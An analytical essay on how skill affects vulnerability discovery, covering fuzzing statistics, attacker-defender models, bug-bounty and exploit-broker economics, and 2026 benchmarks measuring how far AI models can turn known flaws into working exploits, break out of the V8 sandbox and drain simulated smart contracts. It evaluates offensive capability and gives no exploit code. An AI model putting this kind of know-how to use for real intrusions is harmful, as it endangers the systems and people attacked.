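Security writers have long argued about whether flaws are sparse enough for defenders to find most of them or so dense that there will always be more. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found a given flaw that a defender finds, so searching for flaws barely reduces what attackers can use. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, report his argument and add that the most sophisticated study of how often different people find the same flaw, published by RAND in 2017, supports his premise but does not settle the matter.

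*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) quotes two other views. Dan Geer, a security expert, thought flaws were "scarce enough" for someone to corner the world market in them. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly spread, so that removing the many easy ones makes software much safer. Schneier's view fits the fuzzing results well. It also allows for returns to skill, because only better searchers find anything once the easy flaws are gone.

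Data from real projects can test these views only in part. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. Most projects have one session a day, typically lasting about ten minutes. The first session found a bug in 36 per cent of the projects and the second in 20 per cent. By the 26th, the share had fallen below 5 per cent. It then settled around a median of 2.19 per cent and rarely dropped to zero, even after thousands of sessions.

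The share of projects in which a session finds a bug has fallen much more slowly than Böhme and Falk's curve would suggest. If it had kept falling in inverse proportion to the session number, the thousandth session would have found a bug in only about 0.04 per cent of projects. The difference probably comes from new code. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that recent changes had introduced 77 per cent of the bugs that fuzzing uncovered. The steady 2 per cent is therefore weak evidence on whether the old flaws are running out. It also includes many bugs that do not affect security.

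Another approach is to estimate how many flaws are left. Ecologists use the rare species in a sample to estimate how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this method to fuzzing, using program behaviours seen only once or twice to estimate how many the fuzzer has yet to see. Böhme tested it on six security-critical programs, with more than eight months of fuzzing in total, and found the estimates reasonably accurate. Spring doubts that such methods can count vulnerabilities, because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and because the samples are not independent. Even a good estimate leaves out flaws that the fuzzer could not find but an attacker using another method could.

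Spring thinks the supply of flaws is effectively unlimited, and argues this from the theory of computing. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Spring argues that a function that could label every state of any program as secure or insecure would have to determine which states the program can reach, and therefore whether it ever stops. Turing's proof rules that out, so the function cannot exist.

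A program can have far too many states to check, even though a real computer's limited memory makes checking them all possible in principle. Spring calculates that the number of possible states for a program using 3.5 gigabytes has more than eight billion digits. Cryptographers consider a search hopeless when the number of possibilities has 78 digits.

The argument shows that nobody has a general way to certify that a program is free of flaws, but not that every program has many or that anyone can find the next one at a reasonable cost. Spring accepts that developers can prove particular properties of particular programs, and that simpler programming languages could remove whole classes of flaw. He also leaves open whether defenders can raise the cost of finding the next flaw above what it is worth. Returns to skill depend more on that cost than on the total number of flaws. Attackers would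 gain nothing from a program with a million flaws if the easiest took a thousand years to find.

Lohn and Jackson reach a more cautious conclusion from the bug-bounty data. They write that the number of flaws cannot really be infinite, but that people have shown no sign of reaching the limit. They therefore warn that creative search tools could do harm by producing a steady flow of flaws that defenders have to fix. Before release, when the aim is to find as many flaws as possible before attackers can, they think speed is more useful.

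### When attacker and defender both search harder

Better tools help both attackers and defenders find flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked which side gains when both put in more effort. In their model, a product has N flaws. They measure effort by the expected number of flaws found, so an attacker who puts in A units finds A flaws on average and a defender who puts in D units finds D, up to a maximum of N. The defender fixes every flaw they find, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed.

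If the two search independently, the defender has found any given flaw with probability D/N and missed it with probability 1 − D/N. The attacker starts with A flaws, so the expected number of zero-days they can still use is

A × (1 − D/N)

Now let both sides put in the same effort, E. The attacker's expected number of zero-days becomes E × (1 − E/N). When E is small, the part in brackets is close to 1 and the attacker keeps almost everything. As E grows, the attacker finds more flaws but keeps a smaller share of them. The result peaks when each side has found half the flaws and then falls to zero. With 100 flaws, it goes like this:

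| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker keeps |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Early on, the two sides tend to find different flaws, so the attacker can exploit ones the defender has missed. Later, the defender has found so many that few are left to exploit.

An attacker who needs only one way in may care more about the effort of finding a single zero-day. If the defender has found D of N flaws, the attacker needs to find N / (N − D) flaws to expect one that the defender has missed. If the defender has found 50 of 100 flaws, the attacker needs to find only two, which takes a twenty-fifth of the defender's effort. If the defender has found 99, the attacker needs to find all 100.

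Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest treating a better search tool as more effort, so the model also applies to skill. Suppose each side has found 90 of 100 flaws, leaving the attacker with nine zero-days. If the attacker becomes 10 per cent better, they find 99 flaws and have 9.9 zero-days. If the defender becomes 10 per cent better instead, the attacker has only 0.9, so the defender gets the steeper return to skill at this point. When each side has found only ten flaws, a 10 per cent improvement by the attacker raises the number of zero-days from nine to 9.9, while the same improvement by the defender lowers it to 8.9.

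In the model, discoveries grow in proportion to effort, but the fuzzing results contradict this. If each new flaw took twice as much effort as the last, a defender who had found 50 of the 100 flaws would need 2^50 times as much effort, about a million billion times, to find the rest. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that diminishing returns do not change the basic pattern. But diminishing returns could put the stage that favours defenders far beyond the reach of computing power alone, so defenders would need a better way of searching to get there.

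The model also assumes the two sides find flaws independently. If they use the same fuzzer and always find bugs in order of difficulty, an attacker who makes the same effort as the defender gets no zero-days, however hard both search. An attacker with 1,024 times the defender's machines would get ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the flaws found by highly optimised tools may overlap more than those people find today, which would help defenders. An attacker whose tool differed from the defender's would find more flaws the defender had missed, even if the tool were no better overall.

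Finally, the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than developers introduce new ones. In the OSS-Fuzz projects, where developers keep changing the code, fuzzing was still finding bugs after thousands of sessions.

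## What human hackers' earnings, prices and results show

People differ in talent, training, free time and the software they choose to look at, and all of these affect what they find, whereas copies of a fuzzer differ only in how long they run and on how many machines. Bug-bounty programmes record who reported which flaw, so researchers can measure how unequal the results are, but it is harder to work out how much of the inequality comes from skill.

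### A small group wins many of the bounties

*Fixing a Hole*, by Ellis and colleagues, covers 61 programmes over 23 months on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other firms, and 45 months of Facebook's own programme. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), a blog post from a security consultancy, reworks their figures. The 7 per cent of participants who had sold ten or more bugs won 1,622 bounties and the other 93 per cent won 2,523, so the average member of the first group won about eight and a half times as many as the average member of the second. The top 1 per cent were six people on HackerOne, who averaged 27 bounties each, and seven at Facebook, who averaged 39. Those 13 accounts won about a tenth of all the bounties.

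Most of these bounty hunters did not get rich. The seven at Facebook earned an average of $34,255 a year and the six on HackerOne $16,544, though many may have been doing it alongside a job. One person made $183,000 from Facebook in 21 months, and HackerOne (2019) counted six hackers who had passed $1 million in lifetime rewards. Mat Rollings, a security professional who went full-time in 2024, may be more typical. He earned $27,000 in the first half of that year, according to Fortune (2025). Trail of Bits, which sells consulting, argues that hiring consultants is more practical for firms because a few indispensable hunters have so much power over the market.

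Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the distribution of findings among hackers. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) looked at 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found a power law at the top end, with an exponent of 1.63. Each time the number of bounties doubles, the number of hackers falls to about a third, and that rate stays constant towards the top. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) found a log-normal distribution on another platform, Open Bug Bounty, where about 19 per cent of hackers had disclosed just one flaw. In a log-normal distribution the fall gets steeper towards the top, so extreme results are rarer than under a power law.

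Many independent factors multiplied together tend to produce a log-normal distribution. Suppose a hacker's income is hours worked, times flaws found per hour, times the share of flaws the firm accepts, times the average payment. Someone who is 50 per cent above average on all four earns about five times the average. Modest differences in several factors, including hours worked, can therefore produce large differences in income.

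*Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) collected 124,172 flaws from HackerOne's public listings, only about 20 per cent of the flaws the platform manages. If the best hackers spend a larger share of their time than others on private, invitation-only programmes, the public listings understate their lead.

Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014) concluded that the community as a whole, rather than a few experts, plays the key role in finding flaws, according to Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Community* (2015). Their paper, *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors*, analysed 16,446 reports of website flaws from 3,254 people on Wooyun, then the main Chinese platform of this kind. The figures from *Fixing a Hole* are consistent with this conclusion, since the less successful 93 per cent still won three-fifths of the bounties.

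### Equal skill, unequal results

Ellis and colleagues suggested three possible reasons why the top earners do so well: they improve with practice, they have more raw talent, or they are professionals competing with hobbyists. Their data do not show which is right. Many bug hunters are hobbyists or beginners. In the survey for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), 87 of the 159 bug hunters in one group had been hunting bugs for only one or two years.

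Earnings also depend on timing. Suppose a new programme has 20 easy flaws and pays only the first person to report each one. Two equally able hackers each find one flaw a day, in the same order. The one who starts a day earlier collects all 20 bounties, and the other gets nothing.

Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries slow down after a bug bounty programme launches. For a hacker who stays with one programme, the chance of finding another bug falls faster than the rewards rise, so the expected payoff shrinks. The payoff grows for hackers who spread their work across programmes, so they have a strong reason to move to each new one while the easy flaws are still there. Fuzzing also finds new bugs more slowly as it goes on.

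The most successful hackers seem to move between programmes. On HackerOne, the top 1 per cent submitted bugs to nearly five programmes on average. Trail of Bits suspects that some of them specialise in a few kinds of serious flaw, then set up automatic scanners and alerts so that they can search each new programme as soon as it opens. Building such a scanner takes skill, but the income from it also depends on reaching programmes before other hackers. Maillart and colleagues also have no data on how long people spent searching, so they cannot calculate the rate of discovery per hour needed to measure returns to skill.

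Amateurs and elite researchers usually work on different software, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of skill. In *Productivity and patterns of activity in bug bounty programs*, Luna, Allodi and Cremonini (2019) compared HackerOne with a closed Google programme for selected employees. They warn that the people and the software differ so much that a general comparison can mislead.

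### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

A pay rise is a better test because it changes what hackers try to do before it can change their abilities. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, but left rewards for the least important targets unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), by Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using data on 957 flaws and 487 hackers.

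Wang and colleagues measured elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month (211 per cent), while the average payment for them rose from $5,064 to $13,017 (157 per cent), an elasticity of 1.34. For all flaws rated high or critical in severity, payments rose by 230 per cent and the number of flaws by only 55 per cent, an elasticity of 0.24. They suggest that hackers may already have been finding nearly all the easy flaws they could, but had room to find more of the most valuable ones.

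After the pay rise, the number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but they included a small group who found many more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Hackers already in the programme also found more of the most valuable flaws. Perhaps they could have found them all along, and the higher reward made the work worthwhile. If so, a hacker's past results are a poor measure of ability, because they also depend on the rewards on offer.

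This result is fairly consistent with steep returns to skill, since more money drew extra top-quality work from a few able people and hardly changed how many people joined. But Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the productive newcomers were more skilled, worked harder or had left a rival's programme. The sample is also small, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the elasticity of 1.34 runs from 0.36 to 5.39. For flaws in Google's most important systems, the estimate is 7.24, with an interval from 2.2 to 32.

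### What a million-dollar price pays for

Prices are much higher outside the bounty programmes. Brokers such as Crowdfense buy working exploits for customers that include governments, and some publish what they will pay. The first five rows below come from Crowdfense's 2024 list, as Pesoli and colleagues report it, and the last two come from the Google study.

| What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|
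| iPhone zero-day | $5–7 million |
| Android zero-day | up to $5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage zero-day | $3–5 million |
| Safari zero-day | up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome zero-day | up to $3 million |
| Flaw in one of Google's most important systems, reported to Google | up to $101,010 |
| Exceptional report to Google, average in late 2024 | $13,017 |

Google paid hackers more than $17 million in 2025, a record and over 40 per cent more than in 2024. That would have bought two or three iPhone zero-days at Crowdfense's prices.

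The maker of the album software needs to know where the length check is missing so that it can add one. A clear report and a picture that shows the problem may be enough. A spy breaking into one particular server needs the whole chain to work, probably at the first attempt and without alerting the owner. All three flaws must also be unknown to the maker. So the spy pays for reliability, stealth and exclusivity as well as for the difficulty of the work.

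Pesoli and colleagues list the factors in an exploit's price: how useful it is to the buyer, how scarce it is, the demands for exclusivity and timing, the legal risk, and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to the same goal. Even a brilliant exploit for a server is worth little if a stolen password would also get the buyer in. Production costs limit how many exploits people offer but do not alone set the price. Published prices are offers, and not all of them lead to sales.

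*The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by Vlcek, uses prices to argue that AI is not turning the discovery of flaws into a commodity. It reports that the top price rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now between $7 million and $9 million. The highest sum is for a chain of exploits that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by its owner. Vlcek reasons that buyers do not pay ever higher premiums for commodities. If everyone puts the same question to the same few AI models, everyone finds the same flaws, which are worth almost nothing because defenders fix them within days. In his account, the value moves to flaws that only one searcher can find. Each improvement in tools makes more flaws easy to find, but also lets the best searchers find flaws that no one could find before.

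Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells flaw discovery, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Part of his evidence is AISLE's own finding that different analysis tools report barely overlapping sets of flaws in the same code. He is right that a flaw loses most of its value once everyone knows about it. The price series is weaker evidence, because it tracks finished exploit chains. Phone makers have added mitigations over the same years, and people in the trade attribute the rising prices to the extra time and complexity of getting past them. Finding flaws could have become much cheaper while turning them into working exploits became harder, and the price of a finished chain would still have gone up.

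His examples also suggest that large returns need not come from technical brilliance. He calls the flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, an ordinary kind of bug in unglamorous code, yet attackers used it to breach thousands of organisations. It was valuable because of where it was and because nobody else knew about it. In terms of the album server example, the attackers had great reach, and their returns may have had more to do with choosing the right program than with being better than everyone else at breaking it.

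### How long a secret flaw stays secret

Exclusivity is worth millions only if other people are unlikely to find the same flaw soon. The best-known study of this, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017), used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had built over many years. An exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before someone publicly disclosed the flaw. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the stockpile. After finding an exploitable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

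Herr, Schneier and Morris arrived at a higher figure in the same year. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that a second person independently finds 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year.

The difference matters a lot to someone keeping a flaw secret. The figures below assume that the yearly rate stays constant and that other people finding one flaw does not change the chance that they find another.

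| Yearly rediscovery rate | One flaw still exclusive after five years | All three flaws in a chain still exclusive after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 75% | 84% |
| 15% | 44% | 61% |
| 20% | 33% | 51% |

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted flaws that people had reported to the makers of popular software. Many people search the same places in such software, and when one person finds a flaw easily, others are likely to find it too. The RAND flaws had already been selected by a skilled group as worth exploiting. Neither study could include people who found a flaw and told nobody, so both rates may be too low.

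Being first to find a flaw used to give an attacker an advantage that lasted for years, which is a strong reason to expect good returns to skill in discovery. The 22-day figure is less informative because it only measures how fast one very able group worked on the flaws it managed to exploit. A less able group might have needed a year or never finished. If Vlcek is right that popular AI models lead everyone to the same flaws, the old rediscovery rates are too low for any flaw that such a model can find.

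### The same twelve people, eleven times the bugs

Attackers and defenders often work in teams, and how a team divides its work can matter more than studies of individuals would suggest. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on this with 12 people from US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's operations in computer networks. Of the 15 people who applied, eight had less than a year of hacking experience and one had eight years. The researchers split the 12 into two teams of six, balanced by experience.

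Both teams searched a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. A team using the "depth-first" method spent four working days on two programs. A team using the "breadth-first" method could choose from about a thousand others. Team leaders encouraged people to pick programs they could deal with in about two hours, and to give up quickly when they got stuck. Those who gave up wrote down what they had learned and put the program in a queue for more experienced colleagues. The teams swapped methods after the first week.

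Much of the work was writing harnesses, small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs into the code under test. The researchers then ran a fuzzer on each harness three times, for 24 hours each time, and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team | Method | Harnesses | Bugs in each of the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first week | Depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| A, second week | Breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
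| B, first week | Breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| B, second week | Depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

On average, team A found nearly twelve times as many bugs with the breadth-first method as with the other method, and team B nearly eleven times as many. Practice cannot explain this, because team B used the breadth-first method first and found far fewer bugs after switching in the second week. The hackers also did not become much better. Their scores on a skills test taken before, between and after the two weeks showed no statistically significant change, although the result only just missed the researchers' threshold.

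Nosco and colleagues accept the objection that a thousand programs contain more bugs than two. They reply that this is why breadth works, since real systems also contain many programs and people waste time by committing to one too early. The experiment cannot measure returns to skill because it does not compare a strong team with a weak one. But it shows that results can differ elevenfold between two groups of equal skill, or within the same group from one week to the next.

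The better method, which put breadth first, still needed skilled people. Under the depth-first method, novices did some useful internet research early on but then had little to contribute, because the remaining work needed people who could modify programs and read machine code. The breadth-first method gave novices plenty of simple jobs, which saved the experts' time for problems that only experts could solve. In the researchers' formula for choosing targets, the expected profit is the likelihood of success times its value, minus the time needed times the skill required. Needing more skill lowers the expected profit because skill is scarce, and a team should not use it on easy work.

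Counting bugs also overstates the value of breadth in one respect. The researchers chose dropbear and uhttpd as the two programs for the depth-first search because OpenWrt runs them by default and they accept connections from the network, which makes them an outsider's most likely way in. The teams found three or four bugs in dropbear and none in uhttpd. A bug in one of the other thousand programs may be no use to an attacker if the router's owner never installed that program or if outsiders cannot send it any input. Someone who wants to get into one particular router may therefore have to do the slow, expert work. Researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, took that approach to Apple's Safari browser, building their own tools and finding 26 bugs in a year.

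## Tests that give the same flaws to stronger and weaker AI models

A tester can give two AI models the same flaw, the same tools and the same limit on effort, so that most of the difference in results comes from the model. Nobody can change a human hacker's talent while holding their training, free time and choice of target fixed. In 2026 several groups tested AI models this way on conversion, the step in which an attacker turns a known flaw into a working exploit.

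Most of the tests compared Claude Mythos Preview with models that anyone could use, such as Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, in April 2026.

### From two Firefox exploits to 181

In early 2026 Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search for flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos Preview, that model built 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts it gained control of a register, one of the small storage locations that hold the values a processor is working on.

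The two set-ups differed. Opus 4.6 made its attempts during a joint project with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to find and fix flaws. The attempts cost about $4,000 in model use. Anthropic later turned the exercise into a benchmark that gives a model 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found. It runs the JavaScript engine on its own, without the sandbox that confines it in the real browser. The two exploits that Opus 4.6 wrote also worked only with the sandbox off.

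There are only 50 categories of crash, so most of the 181 exploits must repeat a success from another attempt. An attacker usually needs one good exploit per flaw, so the number of different flaws exploited matters more than the number of exploits. Mythos Preview exploited at most about 50 flaws, and Opus 4.6 exploited one or two. That gap is still large, but it is smaller than the gap between 181 exploits and two, and some of it may come from the change in set-up.

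Carlini and colleagues also describe a test in which Anthropic ran each model once on the same set of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash the model could cause on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third, and never took complete control of a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many, and a handful at the next two. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

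### Most models can trigger a flaw, but few can use it

The ability to crash a program no longer separates the best models. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in 188 projects, a model receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the fixed one. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 74 per cent and that Mythos Preview has nearly reached the highest possible score. It puts that maximum at about 95 per cent because some descriptions are too vague.

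*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested what AI models can do with a flaw after triggering a crash. Lee and Brumley are computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty company. They chose 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and gave each model a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. They left on all of V8's usual mitigations, including a sandbox that isolates the memory where a web page keeps its data.

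Lee and Brumley graded 16 capabilities in five groups, ordered from lowest to highest. The first is running the faulty code at all, and the second is triggering the flaw. The third is building a primitive that works inside the sandbox, such as reading memory there. The fourth is reading or writing memory outside the sandbox, and the fifth is running the model's own code. An automatic grader checks each step with random secrets that change every time, so a model cannot pass by printing the expected answer. Each model had three runs per flaw, and the best result counted. Each run had at most 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool.

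Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws and built a primitive from 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered 23 and built a primitive from 16. Neither got past the sandbox. Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, triggered five and got no further. GPT-5.5 came closest to Mythos Preview. The percentages below show how often each model passed a step, counting only the flaws on which it had passed the previous step.

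| Step | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Ratio of flaws that reached this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger the flaw | 37 of 41 (90%) | 27 of 41 (66%) | 1.4 |
| Build a primitive inside the sandbox | 35 of 37 (95%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 2.7 |
| Get past the sandbox | 21 of 35 (60%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 10.5 |
| Take control of the program | 18 of 21 (86%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 18 |

Mythos Preview ran its own code on all 18 flaws that it took to the last step. GPT-5.5 took one flaw to the last step but did not run its own code on it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, adds a second set of runs in which the testers' software prompted models to keep going when they stopped early. Across the two sets, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so on any.

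These results appear to follow the chain formula. Mythos Preview was only 1.4 times as good as GPT-5.5 at triggering flaws, but it also led at every later step, and the leads multiplied to a factor of 18. That factor is uncertain because GPT-5.5 took control on only one flaw. If it had done so on two, the factor would have been nine.

Unlike the four barriers in the invented example, these steps are not equally hard. The sandbox alone accounts for a factor of nearly four. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview almost always gets from a primitive inside the sandbox to one outside it, but they count only the 21 flaws where it succeeded. Over all 35 flaws with a primitive, it failed to get out of the sandbox 40 per cent of the time, so the sandbox is the hardest barrier even for Mythos Preview, the strongest model.

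The weaker models seem unable to exploit some kinds of flaw. Several public models built primitives from flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages. None built them from flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which turns JavaScript into machine code while the page runs. Mythos Preview built them from both kinds.

Although the models got equal turns, a run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average and one with GPT-5.5 cost $51, so the same money would have bought four times as many attempts with the weaker model.

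### What happens when the barriers go back up

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, tested the effect of mitigations directly. Its benchmark has 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw, so it does not have to find or reproduce it. It succeeds if it runs code it has no permission to run, uses that access to read a secret, and exploits the intended flaw, as judged by an AI.

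Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per flaw, with the main mitigations switched off. They then repeated the successful tasks with standard mitigations, such as randomised memory layouts and the V8 sandbox, switched on.

| Model | Successes out of 898, mitigations off | Successes when repeated with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
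| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mitigations reduced every model's successes, but the weaker models lost proportionally more. Mythos Preview had about three times as many successes as GPT-5.4 with mitigations off and 15 times as many with them on. Compared with GPT-5.5, it had 1.3 times as many with them off and 2.1 times as many with them on. Adding mitigations therefore reduces the total number of working exploits but increases the best attacker's relative advantage over the rest.

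The ranking also depends on what counts as a success. Models often got in through a different flaw from the one they were given, sometimes a more useful one nearby. If every break-in counts, Mythos Preview had 226 successes, GPT-5.5 had 210 and Opus 4.6 had 36. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 almost disappears, and its lead over Opus 4.6 falls from about tenfold to about sixfold. This wider count is more relevant to an attacker who only wants to get in and doesn't care which flaw they use. Because most programs have several flaws, a weaker attacker has more chances to find one they can exploit.

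Even the best model, Mythos Preview, exploited only 12 flaws in the Linux kernel, while GPT-5.5 exploited 22. Wang and colleagues consider kernel flaws the hardest group, because other processes keep changing the kernel's memory and many of the flaws depend on precise timing. Across all three groups, 56 flaws were exploited only by Mythos Preview and 26 only by GPT-5.5. A defender who used only Mythos Preview to decide which flaws are dangerous would have missed those 26.

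Extra time helps to show whether a model that fails at a barrier was unlucky or cannot get past it. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 had nearly all its successes within 30 minutes, with 15 after two hours and 16 after six. Mythos Preview had 127 after two hours, fewer than in the main test, and 204 after six. The small gain for Opus 4.6 suggests that it met barriers it could not pass.

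A stronger model could still score much higher than Mythos Preview. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that an attacker could use about 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws to run code with the mitigations off. That is roughly 580 flaws, so Mythos Preview's 204 successes are about a third of what is possible.

### Counting stolen money

SCONE-bench measures how much money a model can steal from smart contracts in a simulation. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in one can take the funds directly. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. On contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together stole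 $4.6 million in simulated attacks.

Cheng and colleagues later ran a smaller version with 12 contracts that were exploited in 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Each model had eight tries per contract. Mythos Preview took $35 million, and the next best model took about $20 million. Most of the difference came from contracts that only Mythos Preview could exploit. The extra skill paid well, but the amount depended on how much money happened to be in the few contracts the other models missed.

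Anthropic reports that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months across its models since Opus 4.5. At that rate it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, and this growth reflects a handful of very large contracts more than skill. Cheng and colleagues write that the trend has not yet levelled off. But Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, so its successors can improve on this set only by taking more money from each contract.

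The simulation also credits each model that exploits a contract with the full amount, but on a real blockchain the first thief would empty the contract and leave nothing for the others.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

Besides writing an exploit, an intruder usually has to move through several machines to reach anything valuable. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI agents can do this using "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with flaws arranged in a chain. An agent has to find and carry out the whole attack by itself. The institute normally scores a model by the average number of steps it completes.

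Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and that no other model completed it in ten. This is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it looks, because a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time.

Epoch AI used the institute's results from runs of up to 100 million tokens for almost every model. It made an exception for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, because the model had stopped making progress long before a limit of 10 million. As in the six-hour runs with Opus 4.6, a bigger budget doesn't help a model that has stopped making progress.

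Irregular has a similar benchmark, on which a run counts only if the model completes the entire attack. In figures collected by Epoch AI, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 36.7 per cent, Mythos Preview scored 29.2 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 16.6 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark never completed an attack. Mythos 5 succeeded only about twice as often as Opus 4.8, a much smaller gap than the one between Mythos Preview and older models on ExploitGym. Opus 4.8 is also newer than the Claude models in the ExploitGym test.

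### Whether a better scaffold can replace a better model

A model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results. Some people argue that a weaker model in a good scaffold can match a stronger one. According to Epoch AI, Vlcek's company AISLE claims that even some small models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. That is plausible, but recognising a flaw is an early step, and in the ExploitBench results, models differ much more at later steps.

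Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in their own simple scaffold and in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming work. With Codex, the model built primitives from 20 flaws instead of 13, at about a fifth of the cost, and exploited one flaw to run its own code instead of none. Cheng and colleagues, writing a week later, count two such flaws. Either way, Codex closed very little of the 18-flaw gap to Mythos Preview.

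They concluded that the weaker models lacked reasoning ability rather than time, because many runs ended with turns to spare. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) question this inference in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, because a run that ends early may only show that the model stopped trying. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Left to themselves, both models gave up before using 2,000 turns in more than 90 per cent of runs.

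When a model kept giving up, Kang and colleagues' scaffold made it summarise its progress and start again from the summary. The model also had to mark as unproven any claim that a step was impossible. In 83 per cent of the DeepSeek runs that used an earlier version of the scaffold, at least one summary contained such a claim. In 10.6 per cent of the cases where DeepSeek had made such a claim, it later did what it had called impossible.

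The new scaffold was tested with DeepSeek and MiMo on the 21 ExploitBench flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited. When the models could choose when to stop, neither managed to run its own code through any of the flaws. With the scaffold, DeepSeek did so on two and MiMo on five. So some of the weaker models' failures came from giving up too soon, which a better scaffold can fix.

Even with the scaffold and 2,000 turns per run, they did not match Mythos Preview, which had only 300 turns. Extra turns also soon helped much less. With the earlier scaffold, DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 of the 16 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. This resembles the fuzzing results, where each new bug took far more fuzzing to find than the last. Nobody has reported how Mythos Preview does with the same scaffold and 2,000 turns, but its steady progress over six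 hours in ExploitGym suggests that it would also improve.

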